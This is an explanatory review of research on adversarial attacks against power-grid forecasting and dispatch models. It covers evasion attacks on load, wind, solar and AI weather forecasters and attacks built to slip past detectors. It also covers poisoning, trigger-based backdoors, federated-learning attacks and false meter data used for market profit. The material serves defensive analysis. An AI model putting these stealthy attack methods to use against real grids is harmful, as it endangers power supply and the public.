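A grid has less room for error when recovering from a blackout. Few generators are running, and demand can jump above normal when customers reconnect, partly because many appliances start at once. A local network may restart as several microgrids, small sections that each run on their own generators and reconnect customers in stages. If the plan for a stage underestimates demand, the microgrid may not have enough flexible generation to cover the difference.

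*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* examines this case on a standard 123-bus test network divided into four microgrids. The forecasters use 72 hours of past data. The attack alters only the weather readings that most influence the forecast. With ten altered values, it raised forecast error 2.4 times as much as a standard gradient attack for one type of forecaster and 3.4 times as much for the other. Limiting the number of values an attacker can alter may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

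The researchers planned the restoration with the false forecasts and then checked each stage against the true demand. Three of the four microgrids failed at some stage. In the worst case, four altered inputs left 81% of a microgrid's load without power. The other two that failed lost about 22% of their load with six altered inputs and 1% with eight, respectively.

The worst failure involved a forecast error of less than 1%. In a detailed run with eight altered inputs, the false forecast for the second stage was 2,822 kilowatts, while the true load was 2,844 kilowatts. The microgrid had absorbed an error of almost the same size in the first stage. By the second stage, however, the plan had fixed the output of most generators, and the model limited how quickly the others could respond. The 22-kilowatt gap exceeded that limit, so the model counted the whole stage as a failure.

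This makes the result more worrying as evidence about the plan than about attacks. The study assumes an otherwise accurate forecast, but an error of less than 1% is smaller than the average error without an attack in the Swiss study, and demand in a small area is usually harder to predict than demand across a country. A plan this tight would probably fail because of ordinary forecast errors too. Operators restoring a real network would also see the shortfall and could reconnect fewer customers at a time, which the feasibility check doesn't allow for. The researchers recommend holding more flexible generation for the later stages.

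### Live data and newer forecasters

In most of these attacks, the attacker can prepare changes to a whole dataset in advance. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, studied an attacker who sees only recent electricity readings as they arrive and must decide at each moment whether to interfere. They used minute-by-minute data from one household and from 25 homes in Austin, Texas. Their attacker knows the model's internals and alters fewer than 10% of the time steps.

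The paper reports errors up to 2.17 times as large as those of a rival attack on the first dataset and 2.42 times as large on the second. The rival attack altered a similar share of the data. The ratios cover only the moments of attack and don't compare the method with clean forecasts. The method alters data when the forecaster's prediction interval, the range in which it expects the true value to fall, is wider than usual. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe this as high confidence, but a wide interval normally means that the model is less certain. The attack may therefore be choosing moments when the forecast would have been poor anyway, and it is hard to tell how much the timing adds without the clean forecast's error at those moments.

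The detection results are more worrying for a defender. The researchers tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how the model represents its inputs, and scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. For one attack on the single household, the detector scored 0.369 against the rival method but only 0.165 against theirs. However, the study does not simulate dispatch, and one home's demand a minute ahead barely affects which power plants an operator starts. To matter for the grid, an attack would have to shift the forecasts for many homes in the same direction or alter a forecast of their combined demand.

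Newer forecasters are vulnerable too. Time-series foundation models learn from large datasets from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models, with and without knowledge of their internals, on data that included energy series. Small changes to the inputs could reverse a forecast's trend, make it drift steadily upward or downward, or shift only selected hours. Shifting selected hours is the most relevant to unit commitment, because an attacker could lower the forecast evening peak and leave the rest of the day looking normal. The researchers also found that the most recent inputs were usually the most vulnerable, so an attacker might not need to alter a long record.

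Foundation models also performed badly on data with non-adversarial faults. *TS-Fault* (2026) compares 21 forecasters on clean data and on data with structural faults, such as disrupted patterns over time or between related series. The three foundation models were among the most accurate on clean data but had the three largest errors on faulty data. The paper suggests that they rely heavily on patterns learned in training and can't adjust when a fault breaks those patterns. These faults are much cruder than a temperature change of a few degrees, so the ranking might differ under a stealthy attack. But an operator who chose a forecaster only for its accuracy on clean data could end up with one that handles bad data worse than the model it replaced.

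## Can wind, solar and weather forecasts be manipulated?

In simulations, researchers have manipulated these forecasts in two ways. Some attacks falsify the weather data that a model converts into expected wind or solar output. Others alter the starting data of the AI model that produces the weather forecast, which makes everything built on that forecast wrong. The damage depends heavily on the model. Changing the wind speeds in the input data by half a metre per second made a forecast for the whole of Germany useless but hardly affected forecasts for single wind farms.

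### What a false wind speed or cloud ought to do

Physics gives a rough idea of how much a false weather figure should change a forecast. *R2Energy* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of wind and solar forecasting, uses the power curve of a common wind turbine. The turbine starts producing power at a wind speed of about 3 metres per second (m/s), reaches full output at about 12.5 m/s, and shuts down at 25 m/s.

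The energy in wind rises with the cube of its speed. On a simplified power curve that follows the cube up to 12.5 m/s, an extra 0.5 m/s adds about 2% of the turbine's capacity at 5 m/s and about 8% at 10 m/s. From 12.5 m/s the turbine is at full output, so extra wind adds nothing until 25 m/s, when the turbine shuts down and its output falls to zero. A false wind speed should therefore do most harm when the wind is fairly strong but turbines are not yet at full output, or when a storm is close to shutting them down.

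For solar panels, Sheng and colleagues use a simpler formula:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{R}{1000}\,\bigl[1-0.0035\,(T-25)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is output as a share of capacity, $R$ is sunlight in watts per square metre, and $T$ is the air temperature in degrees Celsius. A 10% error in sunlight moves the forecast by 10%, while a 10°C error in temperature moves it by about 3.5%. An attacker could therefore shift a solar forecast much more with false cloud data than with false temperatures.

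A neural network isn't bound by either formula, so a small false change in its input can shift its forecast far more than the same real change would shift the output of a turbine or panel.

### One farm and a whole country

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial attacks on two kinds of forecaster in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. For each of ten Australian wind farms, they trained an LSTM using the farm's output over the past 12 hours and wind speed forecasts for the next eight. For Germany, they used a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, whose inputs were maps of forecast wind speed. Each map covered the country and its surroundings with a grid of 100 by 85 cells, and the network used five hours of maps to predict each hour's output.

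The attacker knew both models completely but could change only the wind speeds, each by at most about 0.5 m/s. According to the power curve of the researchers' reference turbine, a real change of that size would change output by at most 10% of capacity. The researchers also tried 100 sets of random changes of the same size and kept the most damaging set.

The table gives the root mean square error, a measure that weights large errors more heavily, as a percentage of installed capacity:

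| Forecaster | Unaltered wind speeds | Random changes | Attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

The Swiss load study did not include a random test like this one, which shows that the German model remains very accurate under ordinary errors of this size and fails only when someone chooses them. A real change in wind speed of 0.5 m/s at every turbine in the country would have moved output by no more than 10% of capacity, so most of the 46% comes from the model's overreaction. Germany had 63,900 MW of wind capacity in 2021, so an error on this scale would exceed 20,000 MW.

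An error that large might well reveal the attack. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also tested attacks that steer the forecast toward a chosen shape. They could make the German model predict rising, falling or constant wind power, or a zigzag that no weather system would produce. A steady decline is probably the most useful to an attacker, because it looks like an ordinary forecast.

The single-farm models were much harder to manipulate. In one published example, the forecast closely followed the attacker's target only when the researchers allowed changes 20 times as large, roughly 10 m/s. At that size, the false wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast. The attacker had to supply a completely different weather forecast, which a second supplier's data would easily contradict.

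Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The German model takes about 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts, while a single-farm model takes only a handful. With more inputs, an attacker can combine more small changes. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in design, country and training data. The single-farm models could also rely on past output readings, which the attacker could not alter.

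The study doesn't simulate what a grid operator would do with the forecast. The researchers found that training the German model on attacked data made its forecasts much harder to manipulate, but somewhat less accurate when the data hadn't been attacked.

### From wrong output to an unstable grid

Research on attacking renewable forecasts is recent. Heinrich and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Zhang, Lin and Wang attacked several kinds of wind forecasting models, and a 2021 study in which Tang, Mao and Nelms did the same for solar power. Both studies looked at untargeted attacks, which aim for the largest error in either direction.

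*On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) extended earlier work by testing how false renewable forecasts affect grid operation. The attacker alters weather data that the forecaster gets from outside services, as Chen and colleagues did to mislead load forecasts. Finding the exact best changes is too hard when the forecaster is a neural network, so the attacker refines them step by step to reach a nearly optimal set. In simulations on a standard 30-bus test grid, the false forecasts caused severe economic losses and could even make the power system collapse.

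The simulated collapse of a 30-bus grid shows what a bad forecast can lead to, but it is weak evidence about how likely that is. As with the Swiss load results, much depends on how much reserve the simulated operator has and how well it can correct the schedule.

Two studies from 2026 focus on attacks that avoid detection. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, built a neural-network wind forecaster and a detector to protect it, then designed an attack against both. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and tries to rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual data less accurately than familiar data, so a large error is treated as suspicious. This detector also uses the relationships between neighbouring time periods, which should help it detect wind speeds that change erratically from hour to hour.

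In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)-\lambda\,R(x+\delta)$$

where $L$ is the forecast error, $R$ is the detector's rebuilding error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about stealth. With $\lambda$ at zero, the attack does as much damage as it can and ignores the detector. Raising $\lambda$ gives up some damage for a better chance of passing as normal data. Liang and colleagues report a favourable balance between the two.

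Their result implies that tests against older attacks can overstate how much protection a detector gives, because it may catch nearly every attack that wasn't designed to evade it and still miss one that was. To design such an attack, however, the attacker needs to know both the detector and the forecaster.

*Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to avoid detection, limiting how many inputs the attack alters. With fewer false values, there is less to detect, and an attacker might need to compromise fewer data sources.

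### Altering the weather forecast itself

All of these attacks falsify weather data on its way to a power forecaster. An attacker could instead try to make the weather service itself issue a wrong forecast.

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state on a global grid. Forecasting centres produce this estimate by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short-range forecast from the previous estimate. Satellites supply about 90% of the observations, and ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft supply the rest.

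In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, an AI weather model from Google that they describe as the leading system of its kind. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, 12 hours later. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible state remains. It then uses this prediction as the newest state and repeats the process.

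This repetition lets small changes grow. An altered starting state slightly changes the first prediction, which becomes an input to the second, and so on. If a pattern of changes triples in size at every step, it is 81 times as large after four steps, or two days. Most random patterns don't grow this fast, but the attacker can search for one that does.

Removing noise from a random starting point makes effective false data harder to find. The same false data can have different effects each time the model runs, and calculating a gradient through all 40 noise-removal steps takes too much computing power. Imgrund and colleagues worked around this by approximating each 12-hour prediction with only two steps, at randomly chosen noise levels. When they used a cruder approximation, the attack changed the wind speed forecast only 59% as much and the rainfall forecast only 34% as much.

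For the main test, the researchers picked 100 large population centres and random times in 2022. They added noise to the estimated atmospheric state from two days earlier to try to make GenCast predict extreme weather at each place. They capped the noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the usual error in such estimates.

| Forecast quantity | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
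|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C |
| Precipitation | under 0.05% | 221 mm in 12 hours |

Adding 30.7 m/s to a forecasting model's wind-speed input would make a calm day look like one with hurricane-force wind. The model would probably predict that turbines would shut down, leading the operator to start unneeded power plants.

Hiding real weather could be more dangerous. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data two and a half days before the peak of three historical disasters. They removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the target region, moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans, and erased the European heat wave of 2006. The false heat-wave forecast showed temperatures of only 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea. Any forecaster would notice that, but the researchers point out that an attacker could aim for a more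 plausible temperature. A believable forecast could leave an operator with too few plants running on a day of heavy air-conditioning use.

### How much data did the attacker have to change?

Imgrund and colleagues summarise the change as less than 0.1% of the measurements, about what tampering with a single satellite might achieve. That percentage describes the strength of the added noise, not the number of values altered. The attack can alter every point on the global grid, which holds more than five million values for each state.

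The comparison with one satellite is an estimate too. About 100 satellites contribute data to the European weather centre, ECMWF, so an average one accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error. The researchers set their limit well below that. This supports the claim that one satellite could add enough noise, but it doesn't show that one satellite could produce the specific pattern of noise the attack needs everywhere at once. The attack changes the grid that assimilation produces, whereas a real attacker would have to change observations before assimilation combines them with other data.

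Timing is also a problem, because the method calculates its changes from the complete estimate of the atmosphere, which isn't available until the other observations have arrived. An attacker would have to predict much of it in advance. Centres also issue new forecasts every few hours, so the attacker would need to keep up the deception until an operator acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this second difficulty but suggest that a longer attack could also help the attacker, because each estimate carries over information from the last.

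An attacker could compute gradients for many of the leading AI weather models without stealing anything, because developers have published them in full. This is rarely possible with a grid operator's own load forecaster.

The researchers also tested whether a weather centre could detect the false data. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming it knew exactly how much noise the data should contain, then checked whether the total noise was suspiciously high. The test caught about 3% of the attacks on wind speed and temperature and 0.2% of those on precipitation. It caught most attacks by older methods, which needed much more noise.

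This result is less conclusive than it looks, because the test measures only the amount of noise and ignores its pattern. An attack that has to push a forecast in one direction may leave a pattern that ordinary errors don't, and a different test might find it. Another check is to compare the forecast with one from a physics-based model, but Imgrund and colleagues warn that this wouldn't be conclusive, because AI models sometimes predict extreme weather correctly before physics-based ones do.

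The experiments also involve only GenCast, on a fairly coarse grid and with five forecasts per prediction. Physics-based models amplify small errors too, which is one reason weather forecasts become unreliable after a week or two. It is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to AI without running the same altered data through a physics-based model. The results also do not show that AIFS, the learned model that ECMWF runs operationally, would react the same way.

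### Changing the forecast in one place

An attacker interested in one region's wind farms or electricity prices would want to falsify the forecast there without causing alarm across a wider area. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib et al., 2025) introduces an attack that changes the forecast at chosen locations and leaves it alone elsewhere.

They first tried existing methods, including the one from Heinrich's wind study, on a weather model covering 1,320 locations across North America, using daily rainfall and temperature data from 2020 to 2023. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. In one example, the older method produced the desired false rain in Iowa, but it visibly changed the input data for places far from the target. It also disturbed the usual similarity between neighbouring places, which a careful check could detect.

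*FABLE* avoids this by separating broad weather patterns from fine detail. For two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$, the calculation is

$$C^{L}=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad C^{H}=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$C^L$ captures their overall level and $C^H$ the difference between them. The attack makes the same split across latitude, longitude and time, then changes the detail more than the overall level. For example, a warm front stays where it was while the small variations within it change. Deng and colleagues found that the attack hit its target about as well as older methods, with inputs that stayed closer to the originals and looked more like real weather.

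This partly answers the objection that attacks limited only by the size of their changes can produce weather no meteorologist would believe. But matching the usual similarity between neighbouring places and days is a fairly weak test of realism. Real weather also follows physical relationships between wind, pressure and temperature, and a test on rainfall or temperature alone can't show whether false data would follow them.

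### How large are errors when nobody is attacking?

Operators already deal with large forecast errors, so an attack matters most if it causes errors larger than those they prepare for. Sheng and colleagues tested 16 forecasters on 10.7 million hourly records from 902 Chinese wind and solar stations. For wind stations in Anhui province, one of the best forecasters, a small recurrent network, had an average day-ahead error of 10.7% of capacity in normal weather and 16.0% in rainstorms. The error of a more complex transformer model rose from 21.5% to 48.6%.

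These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers gave the models reconstructed past weather, which described the wind almost exactly, instead of real weather forecasts. In a rainstorm, the best model's error rose by about five percentage points, about twice the rise that the attack caused for single farms in Heinrich's study. The two studies measure error differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a stealthy attack on one farm could do less harm than a bad storm.

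Solar forecasts depend heavily on the quality of the weather forecast. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (Chen, Zhao and Chen, 2026) simulated solar plants in five US climates and added errors to the weather data that were structured like those in real forecasts. With perfect weather data, a model built from decision trees had a typical error below 3% of average output in four of the five climates. When the errors in the sunlight forecast were strong, about 30% of the clear-sky level and more under cloud, the model's error rose to roughly 27%. Neural networks designed for sequences were less affected, but they did worse when the errors persisted from hour to hour. An attacker who kept shifting a forecast in the same direction would create persistent errors of this kind.

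Faulty instruments also make forecasts worse. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, simulated eight faults, including drifting, stuck and missing readings, on four datasets. In the dataset from a wind turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm, noisy readings tended to harm forecasts most. Two forecasting models slightly outperformed a recurrent network on clean turbine data, but the recurrent network had the lowest error when the data contained faults.

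Natural forecast errors are large, so operators already hold reserve that also covers a modest attack. But the same errors make an attack harder to notice, since a forecast that misses by 15% in a storm doesn't look like sabotage. Natural errors at many separate wind farms partly cancel out, but in the German result the attacker's error is in the national total, where nothing is left to cancel it. This makes it more troubling than the single-farm result.

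### How many operators could one false forecast reach?

A global weather model produces one forecast for everyone who uses it, so a single false starting state could in principle affect many grids at once. In their heat-wave test, Imgrund and colleagues targeted only the eastern part, but the false forecast also removed the extreme temperatures from adjacent areas. Neighbouring operators could then run short of power at the same time and have little to export to each other.

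None of these studies counts how many operators depend on the same weather model, and the number is hard to infer. Using several suppliers may give less protection than it appears to, because they can build on the same public forecasts. Different forecasting centres also share many of the same satellites, so false satellite data could reach several centres. The GenCast experiments do not establish whether changes tuned to one model would mislead another. The attacks on Swiss load forecasts carried over from a substitute model to the real one, but both had been trained on the same data.

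For a realistic estimate, each operator would have to trace its wind, solar and load forecasts back through its suppliers to the underlying weather models and observations. It would also have to work out how much weight each source carries, because an operator that averages four independent forecasts is much less exposed to a false one than an operator that relies on that forecast alone.

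## What can corrupted training data do?

Corrupted training data can make a forecast wrong even when every live input is correct. An evasion attacker has to falsify the weather feed or the latest readings each time they want a false forecast, but poisoning affects every forecast that relies on what the model learned from the corrupted data. Researchers have caused large errors this way in forecasters and learned solvers, but they often gave the attacker more access than an outsider would probably have.

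### A false history and a hot day

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster fits a straight line through four past days. Demand was 800 MW at 20°C, 850 MW at 25°C, 900 MW at 30°C and 950 MW at 35°C, so the model learns that each extra degree adds 10 MW. An attacker then lowers the load records for the two hottest days by 6%, to 846 MW and 893 MW. After training on the altered records, the model's line is much flatter:

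$$\hat{L}=847.25+5.5\,(T-27.5)$$

On a 20°C day the model predicts 806 MW, less than 1% too high. On a 40°C day it predicts 916 MW, 8.4% below the true demand of 1,000 MW. That shortfall is enough to leave unit C off in the earlier example with four generators and a 3% reserve. The temperature reading is correct, so someone checking the weather feed would find nothing wrong.

An error like this can stay hidden until the weather turns hot, long after the attack. But it then recurs on every hot day, so operators who compare forecasts with actual demand can start correcting for it, whereas a one-day evasion attack gives them no earlier errors to learn from.

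### How long the damage lasts

Agah and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that grid models need frequent updates. Each update brings in recent records, which gives an attacker another chance to add false ones. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, describe a poisoned network as distorted until it is retrained, but retraining removes the distortion only if the new training data are clean.

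If a model retrains from scratch every month on the last 24 months of data, one falsified month stays in the training data for 24 successive models, making up about 4% of the data each time. If the model used only the last three months, the false month would be gone after three retrainings, but until then it would make up a third of the data. A shorter history therefore speeds up recovery but gives each false record more influence. Retraining more often on the same length of history doesn't remove false records any sooner.

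An operator who knows which records are false can delete them and retrain the model. Machine unlearning aims to remove their influence without retraining the whole model. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Wangkun Xu and co-authors that does this for a load forecaster. Removing data completely can make the forecasts less accurate, so the method estimates how much each local change to the parameters would affect performance. A second version considers the task that uses the forecast, because the most accurate model doesn't always lead to the best decisions. Both versions require someone to identify the bad data first.

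### Getting past a check for outliers

In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) attacked load-forecasting models whose training data had been screened for outliers, records that don't fit the usual pattern. They altered the load records, the temperature records, or both in public data from a 2012 forecasting competition. All three attacks corrupted the forecasts despite the screening.

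To avoid retraining the model for every candidate change, Liang and colleagues found a formula that quickly estimates the poisoned model when the forecaster is a linear regression. It is easiest to see why this is possible when only the loads change. If $X$ holds the inputs for each past hour and $\Delta y$ the changes to the recorded loads, the parameters shift by exactly

$$\Delta\theta=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta y$$

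The attacker can compare many possible changes to the training data with little computation. Liang and colleagues used the solution for the regression to build an attack on other models, including a neural network, and using a more complicated forecaster did not prevent it.

In the four-day example, the false records can pass an outlier check because they pull the model's line toward themselves. After poisoning, they lie 15 MW and 4.5 MW from the line, while the true record for 25°C lies 16.5 MW from it, so a check that discarded the worst-fitting record would discard a true one. Comparing the records with an independent source, such as generator output, would work better.

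Large-scale corruption of training data can cause serious errors even if the attacker doesn't plan it carefully. All four load forecasters tested in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (2017) gave unsatisfactory forecasts once the corruption became extensive.

Agah's 2024 review also covers research on poisoning the tools that utilities use to detect false data and electricity theft. An operator who screens training records with a learned detector therefore has to protect the detector's training data too.

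### Errors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves a model accurate until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in its inputs. The model then produces a forecast the attacker selected in advance. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they probably won't include the trigger.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, designed a backdoor to disrupt local distribution networks, which deliver power to customers and increasingly take in power from rooftop solar panels. Earlier methods aimed to produce a simple false pattern, such as a fixed shape at the start of the forecast. Their method identifies the part of the forecast that most affects operating costs and bases the false pattern on real past episodes that would have been costly. In one comparison, it distorted the forecast less than an older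 method but caused a larger operating loss, which is further evidence that forecast error is a poor measure of harm.

Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as black-box, with no knowledge of the forecaster's design or training. But their method uses a special procedure to train the forecaster together with the network that generates the triggers. That seems to fit a malicious supplier of a finished model better than an outsider who can only add false records to an archive. Chen and colleagues also criticise an earlier attack for altering half of the training samples, which would be hard to hide.

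Most backdoors also lose one of poisoning's main advantages, because the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the live inputs, to insert the trigger. Planting the backdoor leaves traces too, since the attacker has to write both the trigger and the false pattern that follows it into the training records, as the attack model in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) shows.

### When many households train one model

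Federated learning lets many parties train one model without sharing their data. This appeals to utilities because detailed meter readings can reveal when people are at home. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the update to a central server. The server averages the updates and returns the new model to the clients, and the process repeats. Because the server never receives the records, it can't check them.

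Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, trained such a forecaster with ten clients, each holding data from 21 Australian customers. Without an attack its MAPE was 9.7%. They then had some clients train on false data or send false updates, and compared ordinary averaging with a defence in which clients send only the sign of each change:

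| Compromised clients | False data, averaging | False data, signs only | False updates, averaging | False updates, signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 10.1% | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 25.7% | 12.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 38.9% | 17.3% | 42.2% | 14.1% |

With ordinary averaging, one bad client in ten nearly doubled the error. Suppose nine honest clients send updates of +1 for a parameter and the tenth sends −50. The average is −4.1, so one client has reversed the change. If the clients send only signs, the vote is nine to one for raising the parameter, and the size of the false update has no effect.

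Husnoo and colleagues also tested clients that coordinated their attacks. With 30% of clients compromised and ordinary averaging, the coordinated attacks produced an error of 34.0%, lower than the error from either attack in the table. Attackers who cooperate should be able to do at least as well as those who don't, so the tests probably don't show the worst case.

Another defence is to remove suspect updates before averaging. In 2022 Qureshi and colleagues showed that reversing the sign of updates or adding noise to them made a federated load forecaster much less accurate. They made the forecaster considerably more robust by using spectral clustering, which groups similar updates, to detect the poisoned ones.

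*GShield* (2025), a defence for federated learning in general, shows how this kind of screening can work. The server compares the directions of two updates $u_i$ and $u_j$ using

$$\cos(u_i,u_j)=\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It assumes that the largest dense cluster is honest, measures how much updates in that cluster normally vary, and treats later updates that differ too much as suspect. A reversed update is easy to spot this way, but one that shifts the model slightly in a harmful direction is harder. The server also learns what is normal during an initial phase that it has to trust, so a client compromised from the start could distort the standard. Honest households with unusual demand, such as the only ones with solar panels, might also look suspicious.

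Screening by majority fails when the attacker controls half the clients. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested this by splitting 20 Australian households into pairs and compromising one in each. They trained a neural network to find damaging changes to the energy records. The strongest attack raised the other households' forecast errors by 131% for solar output and 46% for load, compared with 41% and 20% for random changes within the same limits. Changes could be as large as 0.9 on normalised data, almost the entire range if the scale runs from 0 to 1, so a basic check on the readings might well have caught the attack.

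Using groups of five clients instead of two reduced the attacker's share from a half to a fifth and cut the increase to 35% for solar and 1% for load. This shows how much the headline result depends on tiny groups.

Letting each honest household retrain the shared model on its own data eliminated the damage. Solar errors fell to 2% below those of the unattacked shared model, and load errors fell to 11% below. The shared model evidently suited individual households' load poorly even without an attack. The defence works because each household has its own clean records to retrain on, which a utility with a corrupted central archive would lack.

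Sievers and colleagues also tested a backdoor triggered by the time of day, so the attacker didn't need access to live data. It raised solar forecast errors by 48% between 10:30 and 12:30, but also by 25% in the other hours, which would make it easier to notice. For load forecasts, the increases were only 9% and 2%.

### Poisoning a learned solver

Agah, Li and Mohammadi moved from forecasts to dispatch. They poisoned three learned solvers for a simplified form of optimal power flow, using 200 samples from a standard 200-bus test grid. The solvers differ in how they keep a dispatch within the grid's limits:

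- The penalty method adds a cost during training whenever the network breaks a limit. Nothing enforces the limits afterwards.
- DC3 has the network predict part of the dispatch, calculates the rest from the power-balance equations, and then takes a fixed number of steps to correct any remaining violations.
- LOOP-LC has the network choose a point in a simple box and uses a fixed calculation to convert each point in the box into a dispatch that respects every limit.

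In the third design, if a single generator can produce 50 to 150 MW, the network outputs a number $u$ between −1 and 1, and the generator produces $100+50u$ MW. A poisoned network can output the wrong $u$ and waste money, but it can't set the generator to 200 MW.

The attacker knew the dataset well and had a rough knowledge of the network's design, and changed the demand values in the training data to make the solvers call for too much generation. The attacker could change each value by up to 75%. The study doesn't specify what share of the samples was altered, but its description suggests that the attack changed all the demand values by the full 75%.

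| Solver | Gap from the optimum, clean | Gap, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The violation is the average distance to the nearest dispatch that respects all the limits, and the paper gives no unit for it. DC3 came closest to the optimum on clean data but did worst after poisoning. LOOP-LC stayed within the limits throughout, though poisoning roughly tripled its gap from the optimum. Agah and colleagues attribute its resilience to strict enforcement of the limits, combined with training that accounts for the errors remaining after enforcement. LOOP-LC took about 0.07 seconds per run, roughly 400 times as long as the penalty method, but that is negligible for a calculation that operators repeat every 15 minutes.

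The comparison between designs is more useful than the size of the errors. The researchers considered changes of 75% hard to detect because most values in their formatted dataset were very small, but an engineer looking at demand in megawatts would surely notice them. An operator could also test a new solver on a few known cases before using it, and a 220% gap would be obvious. Solver training data usually come from a conventional solver, so the operator can recalculate a sample of the answers and compare them, but recalculation cannot recover the true load on a past day.

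LOOP-LC's guarantee covers the limits, not the truth of the demand figures it receives, so false live inputs remain a separate problem.

### What access could an attacker realistically get?

Some poisoning attacks add invented records to a dataset. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids* points out that this doesn't work on a smart grid, because a utility has to register every physical meter. Falsifying existing meters is more plausible, but an attacker would need a great many of them to distort a regional total. Lowering a 1,000 MW record by 60 MW would require erasing the entire consumption of 60,000 homes that use an average of one kilowatt each. Federated learning makes a few meters more dangerous because a client's influence depends on the update it sends, not on how much electricity it uses.

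Changing the total in the utility's own archive would be far more efficient, but it would require an insider or a break-in. The common assumption that training is secure is therefore reasonable for a well-guarded archive, though much less so for outside data. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) considers organisations that train private models on public or purchased datasets that someone has already poisoned. A utility that buys historical weather data or a ready-trained forecaster is in a similar position, although it can compare the weather data with another archive.

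The least realistic assumption about an outside attacker is that they know the training data and the model in detail, though an employee or a software supplier might.

None of these studies appears to follow a forecaster through an operator's actual retraining schedule. Husnoo and colleagues mention that training can be done offline at any suitable interval, but they don't test how the interval affects the attack. It is therefore unknown how long a corruption would last at a real utility. Measuring this would require retraining a forecaster every month on several years of records, including utilities' corrections to late or faulty meter data, and limiting the attacker to altering one source.

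## Can false data mislead market bidding and price forecasts?

False data can move prices in simulated electricity markets and lead companies to buy power in the wrong hours. An attacker who knows that a price is about to move can also profit by trading on it. But in the most detailed study of a price forecaster, false data that looked normal cost the victims little. The manipulators whom US regulators penalised in New England used much simpler methods.

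### Making money from a false reading

Many electricity markets set a separate price at each point of the network. When a transmission line is full, it can't carry any more cheap power, so prices fall on the sending side and rise on the receiving side. Virtual trading, which is legal, lets a trader with no power plant or customers buy power at the day-ahead price and sell it back at the real-time price, or do the reverse.

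Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) made a first attempt to formalise how false data could make such trades consistently profitable. Their attacker knows the network's layout and falsifies the meter readings used in state estimation without triggering the operator's checks for bad data. Real-time market prices depend on that estimate, so the false readings can change them.

Esmalifalak, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market using Game Theory*, worked through a case on a five-bus test grid. The attacker buys 100 MW a day ahead at point A for $20 per megawatt-hour and sells 100 MW at point B for $35. The prices differ because the line between them is at its limit of 240 MW. In real time the attacker has to reverse both trades, so the hourly profit on a quantity $Q$ is

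$$Q\,\bigl[(P_B^{\text{day-ahead}}-P_A^{\text{day-ahead}})-(P_B^{\text{real-time}}-P_A^{\text{real-time}})\bigr]$$

If nothing changes overnight, the two price gaps are equal and the attacker earns nothing. But two false readings, each off by about 8 MW, lower the estimated flow on the line to 236.6 MW. The pricing software no longer counts the line as full, and both real-time prices become $30. The attacker gains $10 on each megawatt-hour at A and $5 at B, or $1,500 an hour in total.

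A 1.4% change in the estimated flow was enough, because the software treats a line as either full or not full. The real line is still full, so an operator who trusted the estimate might send more power down it. The study doesn't examine this danger.

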